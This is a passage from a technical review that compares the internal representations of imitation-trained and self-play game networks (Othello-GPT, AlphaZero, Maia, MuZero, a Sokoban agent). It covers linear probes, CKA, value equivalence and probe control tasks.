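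Tomlin and colleagues mention the encoding of liberties as a possible reason for the gaps on *eye* and *atari* too. But the imitation-trained network receives liberties directly, which should make *atari* easier. Earlier positions are a more plausible reason, because they show which stone the player has just placed, and the reviewer is usually discussing that move. The same information would help with *overplay*, since it is hard to detect with a probe that a move was too aggressive without information about which move it was. For *overplay*, the researchers suggest playing strength as a possible but unconfirmed explanation.

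### Does playing strength change probe scores?

Recent work on chess shows that playing strength and probe scores do not always rise and fall together. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that takes a board and the players' ratings and predicts the move people with those ratings would make. Changing the ratings changes how well it plays without changing its weights. They selected more than a million positions in which it blundered at the lowest rating but found the best move at higher ratings.

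On these positions, the network chose the best move 14.4% of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89.4% of the time between 1800 and 1999. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts averaged about 96% accuracy, and this hardly changed with rating. For a typical concept, the standard deviation across rating levels was 0.57 percentage points. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, best-move accuracy at the lowest ratings rose to 82.8%. Most of the information needed for the better moves was therefore already available inside the network.

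A large gap in strength can thus exist without a gap in probe scores. However, Maia-2 also learned to predict strong players, and it plays badly only when its input specifies a weak player. The imitation-trained Go network may be weak because it never learned some concepts well, so the difference in strength could still explain part of ELF OpenGo's higher probe scores.

Strength can also affect *where* a network does its work. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Litman removed each attention head of Maia-3, a successor to Maia-2, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. If $m_\ell$ is the total change from removing the heads in layer $\ell$ one at a time, the average depth of the computation is

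$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

When Litman raised the rating input of an eight-layer network from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper for moves that attack the king and queen at once. It also moved deeper for quiet moves and blunders. The average measures the influence of attention heads on a move, not where a probe can read a concept. Still, if a concept appears in a later layer of a self-play agent than of an imitation-trained model, the agent's greater strength is one possible reason.

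### More closely matched pairs

DeepMind had trained a better-matched pair of networks before Tomlin and colleagues' study. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero by self-play and trained a second network with the same architecture to predict human experts' moves. The human-trained network was better at predicting both the moves and the results of professional games, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within 24 hours of starting to train. Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play, but they compared the networks' outputs, not their activations.

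Another of their experiments shows why comparing networks with the same architecture matters. They trained four network designs on the same stored self-play games with the same loss function. Replacing an ordinary convolutional network with a residual one, like AlphaZero's, raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo. Using a single network for both policy and value added about 600 more. Tomlin and colleagues' networks could therefore differ greatly in strength because of their design, even if they had been trained the same way.

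Maia and Leela Chess Zero are a similar pair in chess. According to *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024), Maia has Leela's architecture but learned from human games. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues trained separate versions of Maia for different rating levels. These versions predicted human moves with 46% to just over 52% accuracy, while no version of Leela exceeded 46% at any level. This again shows that the networks choose different moves, but it doesn't show that they encode different concepts.

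In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) later used McGrath and colleagues' procedure for AlphaZero to probe for concepts at two points in a chess network trained on human games. They did not probe a self-play network for comparison. They scored yes-or-no concepts with a different measure, so those results can't be compared directly with AlphaZero's, and the two networks also have different architectures.

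The most promising pair is more recent. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used one transformer design, with a token for each square, to train Maia-3 on human games and Leela-CF on stored self-play games from Leela. The main Maia-3 network has 79 million parameters and 8 layers, while the main Leela-CF network has 191 million and 15 layers. They also trained small versions for both tasks, with 4.9 million and 4.0 million parameters. Both small versions have 8 layers and represent each square with 256 numbers, but they differ in details such as the width of some hidden layers, and only the human-trained version receives player ratings.

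Monroe and colleagues searched for interpretable features only in Maia-3, so they didn't compare the two representations. The Leela versions, like the network in the look-ahead studies, learned from another network's searches. Comparing probes on Maia-3 and Leela could therefore show the effect of learning from search results instead of human moves, but not the effect of the self-play loop itself.

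No later study seems to have run the same probes on an imitation-trained model and a self-play agent, for these pairs or any other.

### Comparing representations without concept labels

Probes compare networks one concept at a time. Another approach is to measure whether two networks treat the same positions as similar. A common measure is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' activations for the same inputs, one input per row, with each column's average subtracted. The linear version of CKA is

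$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if both networks have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, even if their individual activations differ.

No published comparison of this kind seems to exist for imitation-trained and self-play game networks, but work on images shows what one might find. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) used CKA to compare a network trained on labelled images with one trained without labels to represent altered copies of an image similarly. Their middle layers were similar, but their last few layers diverged as each network fitted its own objective. If game networks behaved the same way, scoring each concept at its best layer, as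 Tomlin and colleagues did, could miss a difference near the output.

How similar two networks appear also depends on the measure. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) compared the same two kinds of training by joining the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other. The joined networks performed about as well as those made from two networks with the same training but different random starts, but CKA showed noticeable differences between the two representations. Late layers can evidently use activations from another network even when the two networks organise their inputs differently.

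A controlled experiment on simpler tasks shows that the learning objective alone can change this organisation. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two networks to find the goal in a maze from images. The networks received the same input and had the same architecture up to their output layers. One used DQN, which learns how much future reward each move will bring, and the other used PPO, which mainly adjusts the probabilities of moves directly.

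Both networks learned to solve the maze. The DQN network's activations were similar for places that a symmetry of the task makes equivalent, even when their best moves differed, while the PPO network's were similar for places with the same best move. To test whether this difference came from how the methods collect training data, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network. Its method collects data as PPO does but learns values as DQN does, and its representation resembled DQN's.

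Neither method is imitation, so the experiment doesn't settle the question for games. It does suggest looking at AlphaZero's value term, which could make the activations for positions with the same expected result more similar in a way that next-move prediction does not. A linear probe might miss this change completely, because a concept can be equally easy to read from two differently organised sets of activations.

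### A proposed comparison for Othello

In the first Othello-GPT study, Li and colleagues mapped which squares of the encoded board affect the network's top move. They suggested comparing these maps with ordinary input-based maps for "an Othello-playing program which has the actual board state as input". Both kinds of map have one value per square, so they can be compared even when the networks have different layers and inputs.

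If that program had learned through self-play, it would differ from Othello-GPT in both input and training. The effects of the two could be separated with one network that receives the board and learns to predict the moves in Othello-GPT's transcripts, and another that receives only the list of moves and learns through self-play. Tomlin and colleagues' networks both receive the board, so their results can't show whether a network given only moves would learn to reconstruct the board through self-play.

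## MuZero and a Sokoban agent, which learn their own state or plan

A self-play agent may have less need than Othello-GPT to reconstruct the whole board. A commenter on Nanda's Othello-GPT post argued that an agent trained only for reward would, in the limit of training, ignore every fact about the board that is irrelevant to winning. This would hold even if the agent were given the exact board or had a board representation built in, because using the irrelevant parts would earn no reward. In the commenter's example, a version of Othello has a button that wins the game on the first move, and the optimal agent would learn only to press it.

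Li and colleagues never rewarded the championship version of Othello-GPT for winning, and its smaller training set may explain its weaker board representation. The commenter was therefore wrong to cite it as a real example of an agent that had discarded much of its world model. The argument needs support from theory or from agents that learned from reward.

### What an agent can afford to ignore

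The argument rests on an idea called *value equivalence*. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it for models of an environment. A model gives the reward $r$ for taking an action in a state and the probabilities of the next state. An agent can use it to improve a value estimate $v$ by looking one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

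Here the policy $\pi$ chooses the action $A$, the model supplies the reward and the next state $S'$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. This calculation is called a Bellman update. Value equivalence depends on which policies and value estimates the agent will use, so it is defined for a chosen set $\Pi$ of policies and a chosen set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions $v$. Two models are equivalent for these sets if they give the same update for every policy in $\Pi$ and every function in $\mathcal{V}$.

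Suppose a move in Othello leads to board A, which has one empty square left, but a learned model predicts board B, which is identical except that one corner disc is black rather than white. Corner discs never flip, and the empty square shares no line with this corner, so the last move has the same effect on both boards. Black wins 40–24 from board A and 41–23 from board B. If $v$ is the expected result for Black, both boards have a value of +1 and the update is $\gamma$ either way, so an agent that plans with $v$ loses nothing by merging them. If $v$ is instead Black's final lead in discs, the updates are $16\gamma$ and $18\gamma$, and the merged model is no longer equivalent to the real game.

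Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks trained on legal moves tend to confuse boards with the same legal moves. An agent that needed only values could also merge boards with different legal moves, provided the same player wins from both. AlphaZero can't merge boards on that basis alone, because its policy head also has to predict which moves the search prefers.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as the policies and functions multiply. For $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and known rewards, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave a set of possible transition models whose dimension is at most

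$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big)$$

This reaches zero when $m = |\mathcal{A}|$ and $k = |\mathcal{S}|$, and only the true model remains. A self-play agent goes through many policies and value estimates as it improves, so it could learn facts that matter earlier in training and retain them after they stop mattering for the best play.

They also show that the true model is value equivalent for every choice of policies and functions, so value equivalence permits an agent to discard facts about the board but doesn't force it to. The commenter's conclusion follows only if keeping those facts has a disadvantage. Grimm and colleagues point to limited capacity, since a small model trained to predict every next state as well as possible can miss a solution of the same size that gives exactly the right values. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) criticizes classical methods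 of learning a model on similar grounds, saying they may focus on irrelevant aspects of the environment because they ignore how the model will be used. A network with plenty of spare capacity is under less pressure to discard facts about the board.

Another commenter questioned whether the limit matters for real agents, whose training stops well before it. They also pointed out that many different sets of weights can produce the same optimal policy, and some of them may use a world model. The first commenter agreed that most agents won't reach the limit outside simple problems, but considered Othello simple.

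### MuZero's three functions

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, is a good place to look for discarded facts because its search runs on a forward model that it has to learn. Grimm and colleagues cite it as a practical success of value equivalence. It consists of three networks:

- The *representation network* $h$ turns an observation $o_t$, such as the current board, into a list of numbers called a hidden state, $s_t = h(o_t)$.
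- The *dynamics network* $g$ takes a hidden state and a move and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction network* $f$ takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's two heads.

To choose a move, MuZero encodes the real board once with $h$. The search then uses $g$ to produce the position after each imagined move and $f$ to evaluate it. AlphaZero uses the exact rules in place of $g$.

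During training, MuZero takes a position from a self-play game and applies $g$ to the next $K$ moves of that game. Writing $s_{t+k}^{(k)}$ for the hidden state $k$ moves later, and marking its predictions in the same way, the loss is

$$L_\mu = \sum_{k=0}^{K} l^p\big(\pi_{t+k},\, p_{t+k}^{(k)}\big) + \sum_{k=0}^{K} l^v\big(z_{t+k},\, v_{t+k}^{(k)}\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} l^r\big(u_{t+k},\, r_{t+k}^{(k)}\big) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

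The first three terms compare the predictions with the search's move distribution $\pi$, the game's outcome $z$ and the observed reward $u$. No term compares a hidden state with the board. If an imagined hidden state still contains the board, that is because the board helps predict moves, outcomes and rewards.

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) examined such hidden states in MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The true state consists of two numbers, the car's position and velocity, while MuZero's hidden state had four. The paper projected the trained network's hidden states into three dimensions and compared them with the true states. The network had kept most of the true state space, although it stretched or compressed some regions. It also placed states with similar values close together. Two states with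 almost the same position and velocity could end up far apart if the car needed many moves to get from one to the other.

MountainCar is a weak test of the discarding argument because position and velocity both affect how soon the car can reach the goal, which leaves little to discard. The representation network also receives both as input.

More surprisingly, De Vries and colleagues found that states generated by the dynamics network $g$ occupied different regions of the hidden space from encoded states that should describe the same events. They compared two versions of a successful run, one with every state encoded by $h$ and one with only the first state encoded and the rest generated by $g$. MuZero's loss doesn't require the two versions to match, provided that $f$ makes good predictions from both. A probe fitted to encoded states could therefore fail on generated ones even if both contain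 the same information.

### Decoding imagined boards

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder, a fourth network that turns a hidden state back into an observation, to see what the hidden states contain in board games. They trained separate agents for Go on a 9×9 board, Gomoku (won by the first player to place five stones in a row) on a 15×15 board, and the Atari video games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The agents were modest by DeepMind's standards, with three residual blocks for the board games and 16 search simulations per move during training.

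The decoder accurately reproduced the stones when the network encoded a Go position from its recent self-play games. In Gomoku, a few blurry stones appeared on empty points, perhaps because the board is larger. Both networks did worse on positions from the beginning of training, which look unlike those in their current games. The Atari decoder usually reproduced the outlines correctly but could leave out small moving objects, such as the ball in Breakout.

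Guei and colleagues then decoded the positions that the dynamics network predicted. In both board games, the decoded boards stayed clear for the first few predicted moves but were blurry by move 20. During training, the network predicted at most five moves ahead. Errors grew faster in the Atari games, where the score display, the ghosts and the ball blurred or disappeared.

Guei and colleagues also used the dynamics network to simulate entire games from the opening position. They projected the decoded boards onto the main directions in which the real boards vary. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded path stayed close to the real one despite some mistakes, and they conclude that the network had effectively learned the rules. In the Atari games, only the path simulated from five steps earlier stayed close. A projection onto a few directions can hide a misplaced stone, so this is a weaker test than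 counting correct points. They report pictures and mean squared errors, which can't be compared with the accuracy of board probes on Othello-GPT.

One Gomoku search tree is relevant to the discarding argument. MuZero's search can simulate moves that the rules forbid, such as placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after someone has won. The decoded boards became blurry after such moves, but the value estimate remained accurate. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the network still rated the position as a win for Black. Across 500 games, the value estimates remained accurate for about ten simulated moves past the end of the game.

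This pattern would be expected if the network kept the game's result and discarded a board that no longer mattered. But the blur could also come from the decoder, which had no correct boards to learn from past the end of a game, since real games stop there. The hidden states may differ too much from those it was trained on for it to read the stones, even if they are still encoded.

### A decoder trained with the agent

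The decoder in this experiment is also different from a probe. Guei and colleagues trained all the networks on a combined loss,

$$L = L_\mu + \lambda_d L_d + \lambda_c L_c$$

where $L_d$ measures the difference between decoded and real observations, and $L_c$ measures the difference between imagined hidden states and the ones $h$ produces from real observations. They set $\lambda_d$ to 1 and $\lambda_c$ to 0 for the board games, and to 25 and 1 for Atari. Training on $L_d$ adjusts the representation and dynamics networks as well as the decoder, so it rewards them directly for storing the board. A readable board then shows that MuZero can carry one while it plays well. It doesn't show that learning to win would have produced one.

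With $\lambda_d$ below 1 in Go, the decoded boards had misplaced stones around a ko. One explanation is that exact stone positions are of little use to the agent, which stores them only when the decoder's loss trains it to. Another is that the decoder learned less, because the smaller weight also shrinks its updates. A probe fitted after training would avoid this ambiguity, since it can't alter the hidden states it reads.

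Adding the decoder did not clearly change how well the agents played. In Go, the agent with a decoder was 89 Elo points stronger than one without, which corresponds to scoring about 62% over their 200 games. But with other settings of $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_c$, the rating ranged from 919 to 1131 with no clear trend, compared with 1000 for the agent without a decoder. If storing the board took up capacity the agent needed for winning, the effect on its play was too small to see here. This is weak evidence against the idea that agents are under strong pressure to discard board information, at least in 9×9 Go.

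### Why blurry boards need not ruin the search

MuZero plays well even though its imagined positions become less accurate with depth. Guei and colleagues explain this by the way the search averages its evaluations. If $n_i$ simulations begin with move $i$, whose true value is $\mu_i$, and simulation $t$ makes an error of $\delta_{i,t}$, the average is

$$\overline{X}_i = \mu_i + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\delta_{i,t}$$

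Overestimates and underestimates of the value largely cancel when averaged. In Go, averaging value estimates over 15 or 30 imagined moves gave much smaller errors than using single estimates. The researchers observed this cancellation and then assumed it when arguing that the search still converges on the best move, so their argument doesn't guarantee convergence in other games.

In tests that varied the number of simulations per move, the MuZero agents for Go and Gomoku kept improving with larger searches, and the Pong agent stayed at its best score throughout. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors accumulated in positions imagined deep in the search. A useful search evidently does not require an exact board, but a poor forward model limits the benefit of searching deeper.

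### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

MuZero has a built-in search. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the activations of an agent that has neither a search nor a separate forward model. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve.

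The agent, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three recurrent layers that carry activations from one step to the next. Each layer has 32 activations for every square of the grid. The network updates all three layers three times before each move, and Bush and colleagues call each update a *tick*. They trained the agent on 250 million moves.

They looked for two concepts on each square. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction. The second is whether it will push a box off the square and, if so, which way. Each has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. The labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the episode, so they describe the future, as the probe for move 3 did in the Leela network.

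Most squares have the label "never", which makes accuracy a poor measure. Bush and colleagues used the *macro F1 score*, which averages a separate score for each of the five labels:

$$\text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k}$$

$P_k$ is the fraction of the probe's $k$ predictions that are correct, and $R_k$ is the fraction of true $k$ cases that it finds. If 80% of squares are labelled "never", a probe that always predicts "never" would be 80% accurate but score only 0.18.

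The smallest probe reads only the 32 activations of the square in question and has 160 parameters. At all three layers, it far outperformed the same kind of probe on the raw observation. Adding the surrounding 3×3 patch of squares to the input greatly improved the probe on the raw observation but made little difference to the probe on the agent. The network had evidently gathered information from elsewhere on the grid and stored it at the relevant square.

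This input baseline is easy to beat because a probe given only one square of the observation has no information about boxes and targets elsewhere. Even an untrained network's convolutions would bring in some information from nearby squares, so an untrained-network baseline would separate what the agent learned from what its convolutions provide without training. Bush and colleagues did probe versions of the agent saved every million moves during the first 50 million, which shows how the representation changed with training.

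The decoded arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. In individual examples, the routes grew forward from a box and backward from a target, and the agent sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. Bush and colleagues liken this to a search from both ends at once, for several boxes in parallel. The evidence that the agent evaluates its routes consists of such examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that the routes exist.

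### Extra time to think

If the agent builds its plan step by step, more ticks should improve the plan. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' macro F1 scores rose over those ticks. The labels record what the agent did later, so the rise means that the decoded plan came closer to the agent's eventual behaviour. This shows that the plan improved only if we also assume that the eventual behaviour was good.

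They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each saved version could solve with the five extra steps. This gain was larger for versions with higher probe scores. Both quantities could rise simply because the agent was improving in general, so the correlation only modestly supports the claim that extra time helps because of the agent's plans.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

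The interventions are stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push the last box along a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to make 200 levels of each kind. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

To change its plan, they added the probe's own weights to the activations at chosen squares:

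$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They added the "never" vector at the squares of the short route and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. The edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent for the probe's vectors and for random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe | Agent's path, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
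|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their success rates had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Disturbing the squares of the short route may sometimes be enough to turn the agent away from it. The probe's vectors still did much better in every case, most clearly for box routes in the third layer. The agent also had to complete a whole level after the edit, which a merely damaged network would be unlikely to do.

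The Sokoban agent shows that reward alone can produce a representation of future moves that guides play, without recorded games or a search to imitate. But the agent sees the whole grid at every step, so the experiment doesn't test whether reward would lead an agent to reconstruct a hidden board. Sokoban also has no opponent, so the agent's plans never have to allow for a reply, and its training games don't change as an opponent improves.

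### An agent that sees only moves

Neither experiment settles whether an agent trained to win would drop irrelevant parts of the board. MuZero was trained with a decoder that rewarded it for keeping them, and Bush and colleagues looked for plans rather than for facts that a plan doesn't need. The most informative case would be a self-play agent that receives only the list of moves, as Othello-GPT does. No published study seems to have trained such an agent and probed it for the board. Developers have little practical reason to build one, since the board is available and withholding it forces the network to reconstruct it.

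AlphaZero's method doesn't rule out giving the network a list of moves instead of the board. The search could add each imagined move to the list before passing the list to the network, while an ordinary program kept track of the real board to find the legal moves and the winner.

MuZero is most like Othello-GPT when it simulates a game from the opening position, because after the first board its dynamics network receives only moves. The games decoded by Guei and colleagues suggest that it can then track the stones fairly well. The comparison is still loose, because MuZero updates one hidden state move by move, whereas Othello-GPT processes the whole list of moves in a fixed number of layers.

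A cleaner experiment would train MuZero on Othello without a decoder, use its learned model to simulate games from the opening, and then fit linear probes to its hidden states and to those of an untrained copy. The discarding argument predicts that the trained network's probes will read discs that can still affect the result more accurately than discs that can't, such as the corner disc in the 40–24 game. Probes on a next-move predictor trained on random games should instead make errors on discs that no longer affect any legal move, even when those discs decide who wins.

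## Whether linear probes and their controls carry over

Comparing a next-move predictor with a self-play agent is only fair if a probe score means the same thing in both. Researchers developed most of the checks on probes for use with language models, which read one word at a time. Othello-GPT is similar because it reads one move at a time. AlphaZero receives the whole board at once, so some of the checks measure something else or nothing at all when applied to it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's known weaknesses in language research, most of which have a counterpart in games.

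### What counts as a high score

Whether a probe's score is high, such as the 87.8 in Belinkov's hypothetical example, depends on the baseline it is compared with, such as a probe's score on a network with random weights. This baseline can be close to the score on a trained network. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained recurrent network on top of the word vectors of ELMo, a language model, and a linear probe on it identified 96.3% of parts of speech. The same probe on ELMo's own second layer identified 96.6%.

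An untrained network is a natural baseline for probes on Othello-GPT. Before the first layer, the vector at the latest token encodes only that move and its place in the sequence, so a probe can recover very little of the board from it. Attention heads with random weights still add information about earlier moves, and linear probes on the untrained network reach about 73% accuracy.

A stricter floor comes from *How High Is 0.6?*, a 2026 preprint whose summaries of the moves never compute a flip. The richest one describes the board as it would look if discs never changed colour, and it is enough to classify about 80% of squares. The preprint then expresses a probe's score $s$ as a share of the gap between the floor $f$ and the best possible score $c$:

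$$U = \frac{s - f}{c - f}$$

In Othello $c$ is 1, because the moves determine the board.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy (%) | Floor (%) | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 74.5 | 80 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 89.2 | 80 | 0.45 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 98.6 | 81 | 0.92 |

The preprint's probes had only about 4,700 training positions per square, so the negative value makes the original work look worse than it should. Li and colleagues' best linear probe for colour reached 79.6%, about the same as the floor. The floor could also be higher, since a summary that approximated flips with rules of thumb would do better. The result for owner labels exceeds the current floor by the widest margin, so it is the least likely to fall below a higher one.

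Probes of AlphaZero's layers should be compared with a linear probe on the network's input, because the input already contains the board. But this baseline is not enough on its own. The input has 8 × 8 × 119 = 7,616 numbers while a layer has 16,384, and even random convolutions compute combinations of neighbouring squares that a linear probe on the input can't form. A probe for a concept can therefore do better on a layer than on the input before the network has been trained, as happened for two concepts in Hammersborg and Strümke's agent for 6×6 chess.

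### Random labels that a probe can learn

Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word a random label that stays the same in the training and test sentences, so a probe that memorises the labels in training can reuse them at test. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest. A high control score therefore shows that the probe has enough capacity to memorise word labels.

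McGrath and colleagues instead drew a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for each chess position, after removing duplicate positions. Let $c$ be the number for a test position and $\hat{c}$ the probe's prediction. The prediction depends on the training data and on the test position's activations, and neither contains any information about $c$. The expected squared error is therefore

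$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-\hat{c})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[c^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{c}] + \mathbb{E}[\hat{c}^2] = 1 + \mathbb{E}[\hat{c}^2]$$

Always predicting the average gives an error of 1, so on a large test set $r^2$ is about $-\mathbb{E}[\hat{c}^2]$, which can't be above zero. This holds for any probe, including a linear probe, a deep network or a lookup table of every training position.

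A probe's capacity to fit noise would show up in its score on the training positions. Without a penalty on its weights, a linear probe with $p$ weights explains on average a share $p/(N-1)$ of the variance of $N$ random numbers, provided no activation is redundant. With 100,000 training positions, that share is about 16% for 16,384 weights and about 0.5% for 512. McGrath and colleagues meant their control to show that the probes detect particular concepts and don't just separate arbitrary points. Testing on new positions already guards against this, so the control mostly helps to catch mistakes, such as the same position appearing in both training and test data.

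A closer chess equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task would assign fixed random labels to something that recurs, such as the squares on which the mover's king can stand. For Othello-GPT, one could label each of the 60 move tokens. Belinkov considers it unclear how to extend control tasks beyond properties of single words, and one difficulty here is that a probe can memorise labels for king squares only if the activations reveal where the king is. The control score would therefore depend on the network as well as on the probe.

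The prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this gap, called selectivity, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a network's representations can't help with random labels. AlphaZero's input gives the king's square directly, whereas Othello-GPT has to carry information about old moves forward to the latest token. Equal selectivity in the two networks would therefore not show that their probes were equally trustworthy.

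Hewitt and Liang found a similar effect between layers of one network. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word itself. AlphaZero's early blocks are similarly close to the raw piece positions, so a probe there may be computing a concept from those positions itself.

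A newer type of control is designed around the shortcut a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed language models at successive points in a chain of reasoning, where success depended partly on how far along the chain a point was. One control gave every state at a given point the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same point, so a probe could learn only how common each label was there.

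The equivalent shortcut in games is the move number. AlphaZero's input has a plane for it, and a transformer receives each token's place in the sequence. Shuffling a concept's labels among positions with the same move number would show how much of a probe's score comes from the stage of the game. This control would work the same way in both kinds of network and would be especially useful for Tomlin and colleagues' opening terms in Go.

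Lovering and colleagues kept the labels in Hex and scrambled the board. They used the same rearrangement for training and test boards, so a probe can learn the scrambled concept, unlike McGrath and colleagues' random numbers. The control also suits the Hex network, which is fully connected and so treats every arrangement of cells alike when its weights are random. Its expected selectivity before training is therefore zero. A convolutional network combines neighbouring squares even with random weights, and scrambling would separate those squares. Selectivity could then be positive before AlphaZero had learned anything, so a chess version of the control would have to subtract the selectivity of an untrained network.

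| Control | What a probe can carry over to new examples | What the gap to the real task measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word | The label of every word it has seen | How little the probe depends on memorised words |
| Random number for each position | Nothing | Little beyond the score itself, since every probe scores about zero on the control |
| Real labels shuffled within each move number | How common the concept is at that stage | What the probe reads beyond the stage of the game |
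| Scrambled Hex board | The concept in its scrambled arrangement | How far the network favours the real arrangement |

### Labels from the wrong point of view

A researcher has to choose a property before probing for it, and the first linear probes for Othello failed because they labelled discs by colour instead of by owner. Owner labels have worked since then. Chawla and colleagues found that linear probes recover "mine", "yours" and "empty" in networks trained on several variants of Othello, though less accurately in early layers and in networks trained on two variants at once.

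AlphaZero's input largely removes this problem by always presenting the board from the mover's side. Scores that a researcher defines as White's value minus Black's can bring it back, unless their sign is reversed when Black is to move. The rotation also creates a new version of the problem. For Black, the encoding flips the board both vertically and horizontally, so left and right change places. Suppose a probe has to detect whether the mover's king is on the kingside, the half of the board where the kings start:

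| King's actual square | Side to move | Square in the input | On the kingside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | White | g1 | Yes |
| b1 | White | b1 | No |
| g8 | Black | b1 | Yes |
| b8 | Black | g1 | No |

A weighted sum of the king's square and the side to move can't separate the two "yes" rows from the two "no" rows, for the same reason that a weighted sum of owner and turn couldn't recover colour in Othello-GPT. If a linear probe does better on such a concept at a later layer than on the input, the network may only have combined the square with the side to move.

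A probe with a hidden layer could handle all of these cases, but it might compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. Hewitt and Liang found that limiting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Belinkov describes a disagreement over how complex a probe should be. One side recommends the most powerful probe available because it gives the best estimate of the information present. With AlphaZero, that advice would make the comparison uninformative, because every concept is a function of the position and a powerful enough probe could compute all of them from the raw input.

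### Many activations and a sparsity penalty

A probe on Othello-GPT takes 512 activations as input, all from one token and with no spatial layout. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), for example, takes them from the residual stream after layer 5, where the board is easy to recover. AlphaZero's 16,384 activations are instead arranged in 256 channels, each with one number per square. McGrath and colleagues point out that the penalty on their probes' weights can hide a concept that is spread over many squares.

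They imagine a channel that is active on the square of an enemy queen the mover can capture and zero everywhere else. The channel contains the whole answer, since adding up its 64 activations shows whether a capture is available. Suppose its value is 1 when active, and let $q_s$ be the share of positions in which it is active on square $s$. If we leave out the probe's constant term, the weight for that square minimises

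$$q_s(1-w_s)^2 + \lambda|w_s|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_s = \max\!\Big(0,\; 1-\frac{\lambda}{2q_s}\Big)$$

The penalty shrinks every weight and removes the weight of any square with $q_s \le \lambda/2$.

Now suppose the queen can be captured on each of four squares in 1% of positions and on each of 20 others in 0.2%, for a total of 8%. The table gives the probe's $r^2$ at the weakest and strongest penalties that McGrath and colleagues tried for continuous concepts. The last row shows the result if a later layer has summed the channel into one activation.

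| Where the network stores the concept | $\lambda = 0.003$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over 24 squares | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Gathered in one activation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

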